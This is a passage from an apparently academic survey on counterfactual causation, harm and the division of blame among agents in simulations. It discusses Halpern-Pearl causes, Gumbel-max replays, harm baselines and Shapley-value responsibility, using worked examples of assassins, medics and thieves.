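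Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a condition called counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if, in the replay where the victim lives, the agent would have the same information when choosing it as it actually had. At its second chance, the assassin actually saw poisoned water, but in the replay it sees clean water. The second action is therefore only a contingency, something we have to control to reveal the effect of the first, and the first poisoning alone is the cause. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also gets this case right, since it lets us hold the second action at what it actually was.

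The modified definition does less well with a bodyguard who must put an antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin watches and always poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the assassin's action is a cause, but so is the bodyguard's, because the victim would live if we moved the antidote to the wine and kept the poison there. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

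Their remedy, actual cause-witness minimality, requires the cause and its contingency *together* to be as small as possible. The assassin's action is enough to change the outcome, so a set that also contains the bodyguard's action is too large, and the bodyguard's action is not part of the cause. They also consider the usual patch for the older definitions, which ignores replays that are less normal than what really happened. Here it would rule out any replay in which poison and antidote end up in the same drink. That would leave the death with no cause, although the assassin clearly is one.

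The bodyguard's innocence depends on the assassin's policy, which we cannot infer from the events alone. If the assassin had chosen the wine by tossing a coin, a replay with the same noise would leave the poison in the wine, and moving the antidote would save the victim. The bodyguard's choice would then be a but-for cause of the death. So we need to know each agent's policy as well as its actions, and Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that we know the policy.

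Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition divides the actions in a but-for cause into two groups. Those that the agents chose on unchanged information form the actual cause, and the rest form the contingency. This handles agents that react, but it has a drawback in the preemption case because only actions can be causes or contingencies. If A and B both shoot and A's arrow arrives first, we cannot hold fixed the fact that B's arrow hit a corpse, because that is not an action. Saving the victim then requires changing both shots, so B's shot again counts as part of the cause, along with A's.

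### How much does the definition matter?

To see how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two players each start with cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, the players see a prize card and all play one card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The two agents under study formed one team and followed simple, known policies. The researchers treated the other team as part of the environment. For each N from 4 to 8, they ran 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure. To keep the results readable, they considered at most four changed actions at a time.

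Even in a small game, the outcome can have many causes. In one five-round game, every player matched the prize each time and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Using the new definition, the researchers found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency for this draw. One agent could have won the game for its team by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5.

With N = 6, the two agents took a total of 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more actions in a cause when they should have been contingencies under counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test included three or more. In most games, the Halpern-Pearl definition also produced at least four causes that broke the minimality condition, out of a total that was typically 13 or more. The but-for test cannot break that condition, because its causes are already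 minimal and have no contingencies.

These disagreements affect how much responsibility each agent is assigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated the agents' degrees of responsibility, which lie between 0 and 1, before and after correcting the lists of causes. The largest total change in any game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula for responsibility. The researchers chose these worst cases to show how unfair a verdict could get, and a typical game may change much less. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility was the most sensitive to breaches of eligibility, but breaches of minimality changed its results in only one of the 250 games. The researchers also treated the two conditions as the standard of correctness, so their experiment shows that the choice of definition matters, but not that people would agree with the new one.

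The same paper identifies a perverse incentive in the Chockler-Halpern measure, which lowers an agent's responsibility when more actions have to change before the outcome does. An assassin that would poison the water only at its first chance has responsibility 1. If it would try again at the second, two of its actions have to change, so its responsibility falls to 1/2 even though it is more determined to kill. Triantafyllou and colleagues no longer let contingencies on an agent's own actions reduce its responsibility, which gives both assassins a responsibility of 1. They also average over many causes instead of using only the one that assigns the agent the most responsibility. In the five-round game, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as they included more of the available causes and contingencies.

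### The cost of looking for causes

A single replay takes little computation, but a search for causes has to try many combinations of agents, moments and alternative actions. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) measured the computation needed in three team card games. An exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps of simulated play for one ten-round game of Euchre, and could take 6.2 billion for Spades.

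Their faster method builds a set of changes by choosing a moment, an agent and an alternative action, then either replays the game or adds another change. It spends more time on changes that have revealed a lot of responsibility so far. When a set of changes alters the outcome, the method skips larger sets that contain it, since they cannot be minimal. The method found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. The searches still allowed at most four changed actions, and a simulated society with dozens of agents and thousands of steps is far larger than a card game.

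When Triantafyllou and Radanovic hid the noise, they drew ten possible noise settings that fitted the observed game, found the causes under each, and averaged the results. The answers came within 0.25 of the true degrees of responsibility in more than 75% of runs. Many stayed wrong however long the search ran, because too many different noise settings fitted the observed game. This is a strong reason to store the random seed.

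### The same odds can give different verdicts

Even if we know every probability in a simulation, we may not know what would have happened in one episode. Suppose a strike has four possible results, with these probabilities for two weapons:

| Result | Sword | Club |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | 10% | 0% |
| Wound | 30% | 30% |
| Kill | 30% | 20% |
| Graze | 30% | 50% |

The simulator draws a number between 0 and 100, then reads down a table of outcomes, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. Suppose an agent strikes with a sword and the draw is 35, which wounds the victim. With a club, draws from 0 to 30 wound and draws from 30 to 50 kill, so the same draw would have killed the victim, even though the club is less likely than the sword to kill and just as likely to wound. If the programmer had listed grazes above kills, the club would have grazed the victim instead.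 Each result is just as frequent in both versions of the program, so no amount of ordinary data could distinguish them.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use an example of this kind to motivate a different way of drawing outcomes. For each possible result j with probability pⱼ, draw a separate random number gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and choose the result with the largest value of

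log pⱼ + gⱼ.

This gives the right probabilities whatever the order of the list. For a replay, we keep the numbers gⱼ and change only the probabilities. The observed result can then change to another result only if that result's probability has risen relative to the observed one's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. With the club, the probability of a wound stays the same and that of a kill falls, so a wound can never turn into a kill. It can turn into a graze, which has become more likely. The Goofspiel experiment used this method, so its lists of causes depend on it.

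Researchers disagree about whether stability is enough to justify using the Gumbel method. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves that it is the only possible method under a classic theory of choice, in which a chooser gives each option a fixed value plus random noise and picks the option with the highest total. This is a natural way to model an agent's decision, but much less so for an event like a sword hitting a shield.

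*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a counterexample to the Gumbel method, in which a system moves from state 0 to state 1 when it could also have stayed in 0 or moved to 2. We can't infer from this whether 0 or 2 would have been more likely if the system had started in state 1, but the Gumbel method raises the probability of 2 and lowers that of 0. The paper instead calculates the lowest and highest values that each counterfactual probability could take. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends these bounds to cases where the ordinary probabilities are uncertain as well.

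Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, suggest choosing whichever method estimates the effect of an action with the least variance. This makes sense for estimating an average over many episodes, but low variance is not evidence that a verdict on a single death is correct.

A simulator's code contains one particular method, so it determines a definite answer, but that answer is a poor basis for saying that an agent killed someone if it depends on the order in which a programmer typed a list. An investigator can check for this by reordering the list, finding draws that reproduce the original episode, and replaying it. If the verdict changes, reporting the bounds is more honest than reporting a yes or no.

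### Is it still the same event?

A replay must also give each event the same random draw it had in the original run. With a single stream of random numbers, removing C's strike gives C's draw to A. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that the program then contains a causal link that isn't in the model, from the number of draws one agent uses to the draws the next agent gets. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes the result in disease models, where two runs quickly diverge after their first difference.

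Separate streams for different kinds of event, or for different agents, only partly solve the problem. Suppose B uses one draw to dodge whenever the victim hits back, and another to strike. If removing C's strike leaves the victim strong enough to hit back, B needs an extra draw, and its strike gets a different one. Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each draw directly from the seed and a label for the event:

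U = g(seed, event label).

The label for B's strike might combine the time, the attacker and the word "strike". That strike then always receives the same random number, however many other draws the program makes. One suggested check is to add a placebo step that uses random draws but otherwise has no effect. If the outcome changes, the draws have shifted. An unchanged outcome is reassuring but does not prove the program is sound.

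Someone still has to decide which events count as the same and so share a random draw. Suppose that, in the replay, B stays away and another agent, E, attacks in its place with the same sword at the same moment. If the draw is tied to the opportunity to attack, E gets B's draw. If it is tied to a particular attacker and victim, E gets a new one, and there is no definite answer to whether E's strike would have killed this victim. Buffalo and colleagues make the same point about a patient who might have met a different healthcare worker. Sharing the draw makes sense only if the model already includes every relevant difference between the two agents, which no program can determine automatically.

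### Deaths that might have happened anyway

Many harmful actions raise the risk of death without making it certain. Suppose agents in a simulated village die in 8% of episodes if a thief takes their food and in 2% if nobody does. When a robbed agent dies, we may not be able to tell whether the theft killed it, but we can calculate the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an agent that was robbed and died would have survived without the theft.

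Take 1,000 robbed agents. Of these, 80 die. Without the thefts, 20 of the same 1,000 would have died. At most 20 of the 80 deaths would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 60, or 75%, were due to the thefts. In general, if the risk is p₁ with the action and p₀ without it, and p₁ is the larger, the probability of necessity is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The bound is exact if theft never saves anyone, meaning that every agent who would have died without theft also dies with it. But theft might save a life, for instance when the stolen food was poisoned. Suppose it saves 10 of the 20 agents who would otherwise have died. Then 10 of the 80 deaths would have happened anyway, and the other 70 (87.5%) were due to theft. If it saves all 20, the figure is 100%.

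Where the answer falls in this range depends on how the simulator uses its random numbers. In one scheme, each agent gets a number between 0 and 1 and dies if it is below the agent's risk, and the replay keeps that number. Agents with numbers below 0.02 die either way, and those between 0.02 and 0.08 die only if robbed, so 75% of the deaths are due to theft. Buffalo and colleagues use this scheme for infections, to separate people whom a vaccine would have saved from those who would have fallen ill anyway. If the replay draws a new number instead, 98% of the dead agents survive without the theft. Both programs have the same death rates, 2% without theft and 8% with it.

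The calculation also assumes no confounding, which means that robbed agents would have had the same 2% risk as the others if nobody had robbed them. Thieves may well target agents who are already weak. If their victims would have died in 6% of episodes anyway, the bound falls from 75% to 25%. Confounding is often hard to rule out in the real world, but in a simulator we can rerun the same episodes with the thefts blocked and measure how often the victims still die.

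## What counts as harm, and what counts as recovery?

A car is about to hit a pedestrian who has 100 health points, and the collision would take all of them. Another agent pushes the pedestrian out of the way, and the fall costs 20 points. The event record lists the pusher as the instigator of a 20-point injury. A but-for test also identifies the pusher as the cause of the injury, because the pedestrian would not have fallen without the push. But the car would have killed the pedestrian, so the push left the pedestrian 80 points better off. To tell a rescuer from an attacker, we need a definition of harm as well as a test for causes.

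### Better off or worse off

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. Let U be the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. Let a be the action, y the outcome that followed, and y* an outcome that a chosen baseline action might have produced instead. In a fixed set of circumstances, the harm is

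h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}.

The sum weights each possible y* by its probability given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. If the simulator has stored its random draws, a replay produces a single y*, so probabilities are unnecessary. If the baseline for the push is doing nothing, y* is 0 points and y is 80, so the harm is 0 and the benefit is 80.

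An agent can calculate the expected harm of an action before taking it by averaging the harm over possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The reaction is equally common among patients who would have recovered without treatment.

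| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility from the baseline, which here is 30 lives for both treatments. An agent that maximises survival therefore has no reason to prefer Treatment 1, although Richens and colleagues report that doctors do. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and their actual outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment.

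Their drug-dose example applies the formula to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to results from randomised trials. They subtract λh from the patient's utility, where λ sets how heavily harm counts, and use no drug as the baseline. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty for harm and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Choosing a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing that effect by 2%. These figures come from the model, not from patients who took the lower dose. They also depend on how each patient would have fared without the drug, which no trial can observe, so the model relies on an assumption about how one patient's results at two doses are related.

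### A poisoned victim is shot

Suppose a victim has swallowed a poison that will kill it in a minute, and an agent shoots it dead before then. This is a case of preemption. The victim would have been dead by the end of the episode even without the shot, so the simple comparison gives a harm of zero. Measuring survival time instead of final health would give a harm of at most one minute, which still seems too little for a killing.

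Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this result by building on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. For them, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility is below a default level, which the investigator has to choose and defend.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

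If we remove the shot but hold fixed the fact that the poison did not kill the victim, the victim lives. The shot was therefore harmful if we take being alive as the default.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by calculating the *direct* harm, which leaves out the effects an action has through intermediate events chosen by the modeller. Here they would replay the episode without the shot but still keep the poison from killing, because it didn't kill in the original run. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets modellers get the answer they want by choosing which effects to leave out.

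Richens and colleagues reply that the question is ambiguous, and give two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to free him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. It seems natural to say that the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the thief and total harm for Alice, partly because she fired to prevent the torture. But this makes the measure depend on motive, which an event record doesn't contain, so it is safer to report both direct and total harm. For the push, the direct harm is 20 points and the total benefit is 80.

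Beckers and colleagues describe a case much like the push, in which a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver. They find that the car harmed the driver but did not *strictly* harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would really have led to an outcome at least as good. By the same reasoning, the push was harmful, because the pedestrian would be unhurt if we removed the push but held fixed the fact that the car missed. It was not strictly harmful, because without the push the car would really have hit the pedestrian.

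This verdict depends on whether the model has a separate variable for the car hitting the pedestrian. Without one, there is nothing to hold fixed, the only alternative to the push is death, and the push does no harm at all. Beckers and colleagues likewise find no harm when a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out, in a model that includes only the rescue and its outcome. Adding options also changes the verdict. If the pusher could have shouted a warning and the pedestrian would have jumped clear, the push was strictly harmful.

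### The medic who walks past

Failing to help someone is usually different from harming them. In a standard example, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but it would be odd to say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues get this result by comparing her decision with a baseline in which she keeps the clubs. If Alice were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the baseline would be handing them over, so she would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues similarly let the default depend on local custom when a customer leaves no tip. The default is the waiter's utility with a tip in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, and without one where nobody expects a tip.

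Suppose a bleeding victim has 40 health points. A medic walks past, and the victim ends the episode with 10. Treatment would have left it with 70.

| Baseline | Health under the baseline | Harm charged to the medic |
|---|---|---|
| The medic does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The medic follows the normal policy of treating the wounded | 70 | 60 |
| The victim's state before the medic passed | 40 | 30 |
| An entitlement to at least 50 points | 50 | 40 |

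*Doing nothing* is a suitable default for a bystander with no duty to help. It also separates harm from neglect, so an investigator who uses it needs to record separately that the medic could have saved 60 points. It doesn't suit a driver, who may well hit someone by doing nothing at 50 miles an hour, so driving simulators need other default moves.

*A normal policy* suits a medic whose job is to treat the wounded. Richens and colleagues use the treatment example to compare a doctor who neglects a duty to give Treatment 1 with a passer-by who has no such duty. If the untreated patient dies, there is a 60% chance that Treatment 1 would have saved them. The doctor's expected harm is therefore 0.6 of a life and the passer-by's is zero, even though neither treated the patient.

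But normal behavior may itself be bad. If every medic in a simulated society ignores the wounded, comparing one medic with the rest shows no harm. In a society of thieves, an agent that steals less than usual would count as benefiting its victims. The normal action can also go wrong, as when a doctor gives the standard drug and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if the standard drug is the baseline, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a baseline is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do, so to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare it with no drug.

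*The state before the action* is easy to read from the log, but comparing the outcome with it gives the wrong answer for both the medic and the pusher. The bleeding caused the 30-point loss, and the same calculation would attribute that loss to anyone else who walked past. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection to an account that defines harm as losing something good, since a loss alone doesn't show who or what was responsible.

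*An entitlement* sets a level of health that the victim could reasonably expect. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm as the lower of the default utility and the utility under the alternative, minus the actual utility. For the medic, this gives min(50, 70) − 10 = 40. If the victim were entitled to full health, the harm would be 60, not 90, because treatment could not have restored the last 30 points. This is a sensible limit, but we can't tell from the simulation what anyone is entitled to.

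Using what the agent would otherwise have done as the baseline may reward bad intentions. Beckers and colleagues discuss a villain who sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Against that baseline, the attack benefits Batman. Under their definition, the attack is a harm because the villain could have left Batman alone.

Considering every available alternative also has a drawback. In the treatment example, some patients who die after Treatment 1 would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 now counts as harmful. On each treatment, 16% of patients die who would have survived with another option, so the comparison no longer distinguishes the treatment that kills people from the one that doesn't.

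The causal definition can also count someone as causing harm when they had no chance of helping. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to help, and another kills him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot and then have the officer attempt the rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer harmed him by the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gets the bodyguard with the antidote wrong in the same way. The simple comparison correctly finds no harm, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

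For most simulations, a replay against a stated baseline is the better starting point, with direct harm added in cases of preemption. Designers should set the baseline before the run, according to each agent's role, so that an investigator can't later pick whichever baseline gives the verdict they prefer.

### Who deserves credit for a recovery?

In a log, a medic gets credit for every health point it restores, but the victim might have regained some of those points anyway. Suppose a victim with 40 points naturally regains 10 points a minute, up to a maximum of 100, and a medic restores 30 points at once. The benefit is 30 points for the first three minutes. It falls to 20 after four minutes and disappears after six, by which time the victim would have recovered fully without help. But if someone strikes the victim for 60 points after one minute, the victim survives with 20 points and would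 have died without the medic. The benefit of the treatment therefore depends on when we measure it and on what happens next.

With several healers, the individual benefits may not add up to the joint benefit. Suppose a victim with 40 health points is about to take a 60-point blow, and two medics each restore 30 points first. Either medic's help is enough to keep the victim alive, so by the but-for test neither saved its life, although together they did. If each restores only 15 points, the victim needs both, so by the same test each medic saved its life. Dividing the credit requires another rule, such as the Shapley value.

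Healers may also react to one another. Richens and colleagues describe a drug trial in which patients who do not get the drug receive extra care. Comparing the two groups understates the drug's benefit, so they suggest leaving out the effect of the extra care. Similarly, a medic's total benefit may be zero if a colleague would have treated the same patient, while its direct benefit is the full 30 points. The total benefit matters when deciding whether a team needs both medics, and the direct benefit matters when judging whether this medic treated the patient well.

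An agent can also heal a wound it inflicted. Suppose A strikes a healthy victim for 30 points and then restores all 30. The healing is a benefit of 30 compared with leaving the wound alone, but A's two actions together have no net effect compared with leaving the victim alone from the start. The second comparison is the right one for judging A's conduct as a whole. Rewarding agents according to the first would give them an incentive to wound others in order to heal them.

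### When does healing cancel a harm?

If someone repairs the damage, the victim may end up no worse off than before. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice stealing money from Bob, who has $1 left, and a colleague then giving him the same amount. They argue that the gift should not cancel Alice's harm. The direct harm is the amount she stole, because Bob would be that much richer if he had received the gift without the theft. Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, there is no harm if the default is $1, because Bob ends up with what he was expected to have.

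This calculation works for money but can fail for health, which usually has a maximum. Suppose a victim has the maximum of 100 points, A's strike removes 30, and a medic restores them five minutes later. If we remove the strike but keep the healing, the victim still ends with 100 points, so the direct harm at the end of the episode is zero. To find the 30-point harm, we have to compare the two runs just before the medic arrives. Adding up the gap minute by minute also accounts for how long the victim was hurt. With no natural healing, 30 points for five minutes comes to 150 point-minutes.

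Another reason not to let a third party's help cancel a harm is that the help may leave someone else worse off. If a robber in Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer simulation takes 10 points and a friend of the victim replaces them from its own, the loss has moved from the victim to the friend.

Healing can cancel a harm when it is part of the action we are judging. A surgeon's incision reduces a patient's health, but the operation includes closing the wound, so it makes sense to compare the whole operation with no operation. Likewise, an attacker who immediately heals its victim causes no lasting loss, though any pain or danger in between still counts. If someone else separately chooses to heal the victim, the victim's final health describes how the victim fared, but the attacker's harm still counts.

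### What harm did the agent expect?

Replaying an episode can show what harm an action did, but not what harm the agent expected it to do. That expectation depends on the agent's own causal model, which we usually can't see. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much we can infer without seeing that model. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each action match the effects that observers measure, and that each outcome is either good or bad.

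Let s₀ be the probability that a victim survives under the baseline and s₁ the probability that it survives the action. The expected harm is the probability that the victim would survive under the baseline but die under the action. We can't calculate this from s₀ and s₁ alone, but it must satisfy

max{0, s₀ − s₁} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{s₀, 1 − s₁}.

These limits follow from the expression for harm in Bellot and colleagues' proof. The formula in their theorem is different, apparently by mistake. It bounds the probability of surviving under both actions, so at an 80% survival rate it would give an action an expected harm of at least 60% compared with itself.

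For the two medical treatments, s₀ is 0.5 and s₁ is 0.8, so the expected harm is between 0 and 0.2. An agent that prescribes Treatment 2 might therefore believe that, of all the patients it treats, it kills none who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills one in five who would have. The limits are much tighter for the village thefts, at 6 to 8 deaths per 100 thefts if thieves don't target the weak, so a thief that understood these odds could not have thought theft was harmless.

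A thief that misjudged the odds might have expected an amount of harm outside this range. Bellot and colleagues show how to allow for limited errors in an agent's beliefs, which widens the range. But a language model that has just joined the village may have little idea how often theft kills there, in which case we could infer little from the village's death rates about the harm it expected.

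## How is responsibility divided when several agents contribute?

A and B each caused the victim's death under the but-for test, and C did not. The test gives only a yes or no for each agent, so we still don't know whether A is responsible for the whole death or half of it. And if three attackers each land a blow that would have killed on its own, none of them counts as a cause, although we would want to assign the death to someone. Several methods give each agent a number instead, but they disagree about as much as the rules for kill credit do.

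### How close was the agent to being decisive?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause of an outcome a degree of responsibility of

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's action critical. An action is critical if changing it alone would prevent the outcome. An action that isn't a cause has degree 0. This is the measure that gave each voter 1/6 in the 11–0 election, and in a 1001–0 election it would give each voter 1/501.

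In the running example, A's and B's strikes are both already critical, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for each of them. C's strike makes no difference to the death whatever A and B do, so it can't be made critical and C's degree is 0. If all three strike at once for 100 points each, each attacker's strike becomes critical only when the other two hold back, so k is 2 and each attacker's degree is 1/3.

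The measure builds on an older Halpern-Pearl definition of cause, which lets an investigator imagine that other agents acted differently, so the answer depends on which imagined situations we allow. Suppose A's 100-point blow kills the victim a second before B's would have. B has degree 0. A has degree 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that B's blow never reached a living victim. But this means imagining that A held back, B struck accurately and the victim still lived. Chockler and Halpern, who discuss the same problem with two children throwing rocks at a bottle, think it may be unreasonable to consider such a situation. If we rule it out, we have to imagine that B didn't strike, which is one change, and A's degree falls to 1/2.

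Engineers can use the same number to find weak points. The failure of a component with degree 1 can bring the system down by itself, but if every component has degree 1/3 or less, the system survives any two failures.

Some evidence suggests that people think this way too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what social science can teach AI researchers about explanation, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which group members counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far each person's count was from the right answer.

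### Which groups could have saved the victim?

The other main methods start from what each *group* of agents could have prevented. Let v(S) be 1 if the victim would have lived had everyone in group S refrained, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, v(S) is 1 for every group that includes A or B, and 0 for C alone and for the empty group. Subtraction is enough to find these values here, but when agents react to one another, an investigator has to replay the episode once for each group.

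An agent's *marginal contribution* is v for that agent alone, which is the harm it could have prevented by refraining while everyone else acted as they did. A and B each get 1 and C gets 0, so the total is two deaths even though there was only one victim. Training methods use a closely related number, the difference reward.

The *Shapley value* avoids the surplus by letting the agents agree to refrain one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the agent whose agreement saves the victim gets the credit for saving it, which here is also its responsibility for the death. With the order C, A, B, nothing changes when C agrees, and A's agreement then saves the victim. A comes before B in three of the six orders and after B in the other three, so each gets 1/2. C never saves the victim and gets 0. For n agents, the formula is

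φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in it. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The *Banzhaf index* uses the same formula but weights every group equally, by 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. It is the probability that agent i's refraining would change the outcome if each of the other agents tossed a coin to decide whether to refrain.

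The table compares four methods on the running example and on two variants. In one, C strikes for 40 points instead of 30. In the other, all three strike at once for 100.

| Method | C 30, A 60, B 60 | C 40, A 60, B 60 | 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler-Halpern degree | C 0, A 1, B 1 (total 2) | 1/2 each (total 3/2) | 1/3 each (total 1) |
| Marginal contribution | C 0, A 1, B 1 (total 2) | 0 each (total 0) | 0 each (total 0) |
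| Shapley value | C 0, A 1/2, B 1/2 (total 1) | 1/3 each (total 1) | 1/3 each (total 1) |
| Banzhaf index | C 0, A 1/2, B 1/2 (total 1) | 1/2 each (total 3/2) | 1/4 each (total 3/4) |

The strangest result is in the middle column, where ten more points of damage from C raise its Shapley value from zero to a third. That equals the values for A and B, which each do 50% more damage than C. Any two of the three strikes are now enough to kill, so the victim survives only if two attackers refrain, no matter which two. In these methods, the size of a strike matters only for whether it can take the total past 100. That seems reasonable for dividing responsibility for the death, but the damage figures in the event record would be better for dividing responsibility for the injuries.

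Marginal contribution gives poor results whenever a death has backup causes. It assigns no responsibility to any agent in the last two columns, even though three agents each dealt a lethal blow in the last column. Testing a team of language models by removing one member at a time would have the same problem.

We could also have asked which groups would have been enough to *kill* the victim if everyone else had refrained. The Shapley and Banzhaf figures would be the same. But in the version with three lethal blows, each attacker's marginal contribution would rise from 0 to 1, because each could have killed the victim alone.

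### Dividing a team's shortfall

In their 2021 paper on blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues apply these methods to policies instead of single deaths. They divide the team's inefficiency Δ, the gap between the best expected return the team could have and the return it actually has. For a group S, they define

Δ(S) = J(π*ₛ, πᵇ₋ₛ) − J(πᵇ),

where πᵇ is the joint policy the agents actually follow, πᵇ₋ₛ is the part of it that belongs to agents outside S, and π*ₛ is the best policy for the members of S if those others don't change. So Δ(S) is the most that S could have improved matters by itself. If the return is −1 when the victim dies and 0 when it lives, and C, A and B always strike, Δ(S) is the same as v(S) and the table above already gives the shares.

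They then list properties that a fair method might have. Let βᵢ be the blame it gives to agent i.

- Validity: the blame never adds up to more than the shortfall, so Σβᵢ ≤ Δ.
- Efficiency: the blame adds up to exactly the shortfall, so Σβᵢ = Δ. (This has nothing to do with how well the team performs.)
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made, so the βᵢ within any group S add up to at most Δ(S).
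- Symmetry: βᵢ = βⱼ if Δ(S ∪ {i}) = Δ(S ∪ {j}) for every group S that includes neither agent.
- Performance monotonicity: if agent i switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′ and J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≥ J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ is what the others do, then its new blame βᵢ′ ≤ βᵢ.
- Blackstone consistency: if the judge has to estimate the agents' policies, the estimated blame is never higher than the blame under full knowledge, so β̂ᵢ ≤ βᵢ.

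Two more properties help explain the results. Under *invariance*, an agent that adds nothing to any group, such as C in the running example, gets no blame. Under *contribution monotonicity*, an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group and can't fall if all those additions rise.

Besides marginal contribution, Shapley and Banzhaf, the paper examines two methods. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without violating rationality. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced the second, *average participation*.

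| Method | Validity | Efficiency | Rationality | Symmetry | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Weaker form | No | Yes | Weaker form |

All five satisfy invariance. Blackstone consistency isn't in the table because it concerns how someone estimates the blame, which can be done cautiously or carelessly under any of the five.

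The strikes show how some of these failures arise. When C strikes for 40 points, the Banzhaf shares add up to 3/2, which breaks validity. When all three strike for 100, the Shapley value assigns each attacker a third of the death, which breaks rationality because no attacker could have saved the victim alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns none of the death to anyone in that case. In the original example, it can assign the whole death to A, the whole death to B, or any split between them, since the shares always total 1. The method itself doesn't require an equal split, though an added tie-breaking rule could.

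The Shapley value is arguably the natural choice because it is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this result to their setting from earlier work in game theory.

### More blame for acting better

The trouble with the Shapley value is that an agent can improve its conduct and get more blame for it. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with a small game, which we can dress up as a story about two medics. Each medic can do nothing, give a partial treatment or give a full one. The patient gains

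- 0 if both do nothing,
- 2 if one gives the full treatment and the other does nothing, or if both give the full treatment,
- 0.9 if either gives the partial treatment, because it interferes with anything better.

At first both medics do nothing. The shortfall is 2, and either could have removed all of it by giving the full treatment. Their positions are identical, so each gets a blame of 1.

Now the first medic gives the partial treatment while the second still does nothing. The patient is better off, and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But the second medic can no longer help, because the patient gains 0.9 whatever it does. Only the first medic could have done better, so it is blamed for the full 1.1, up from 1, even though its conduct has improved.

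This way of assigning responsibility is defensible as a description, because only the first medic could now put things right. It put itself in that position by choosing a treatment that blocks the better one. But the incentive is very bad, because a medic that wanted to avoid blame would leave the patient alone.

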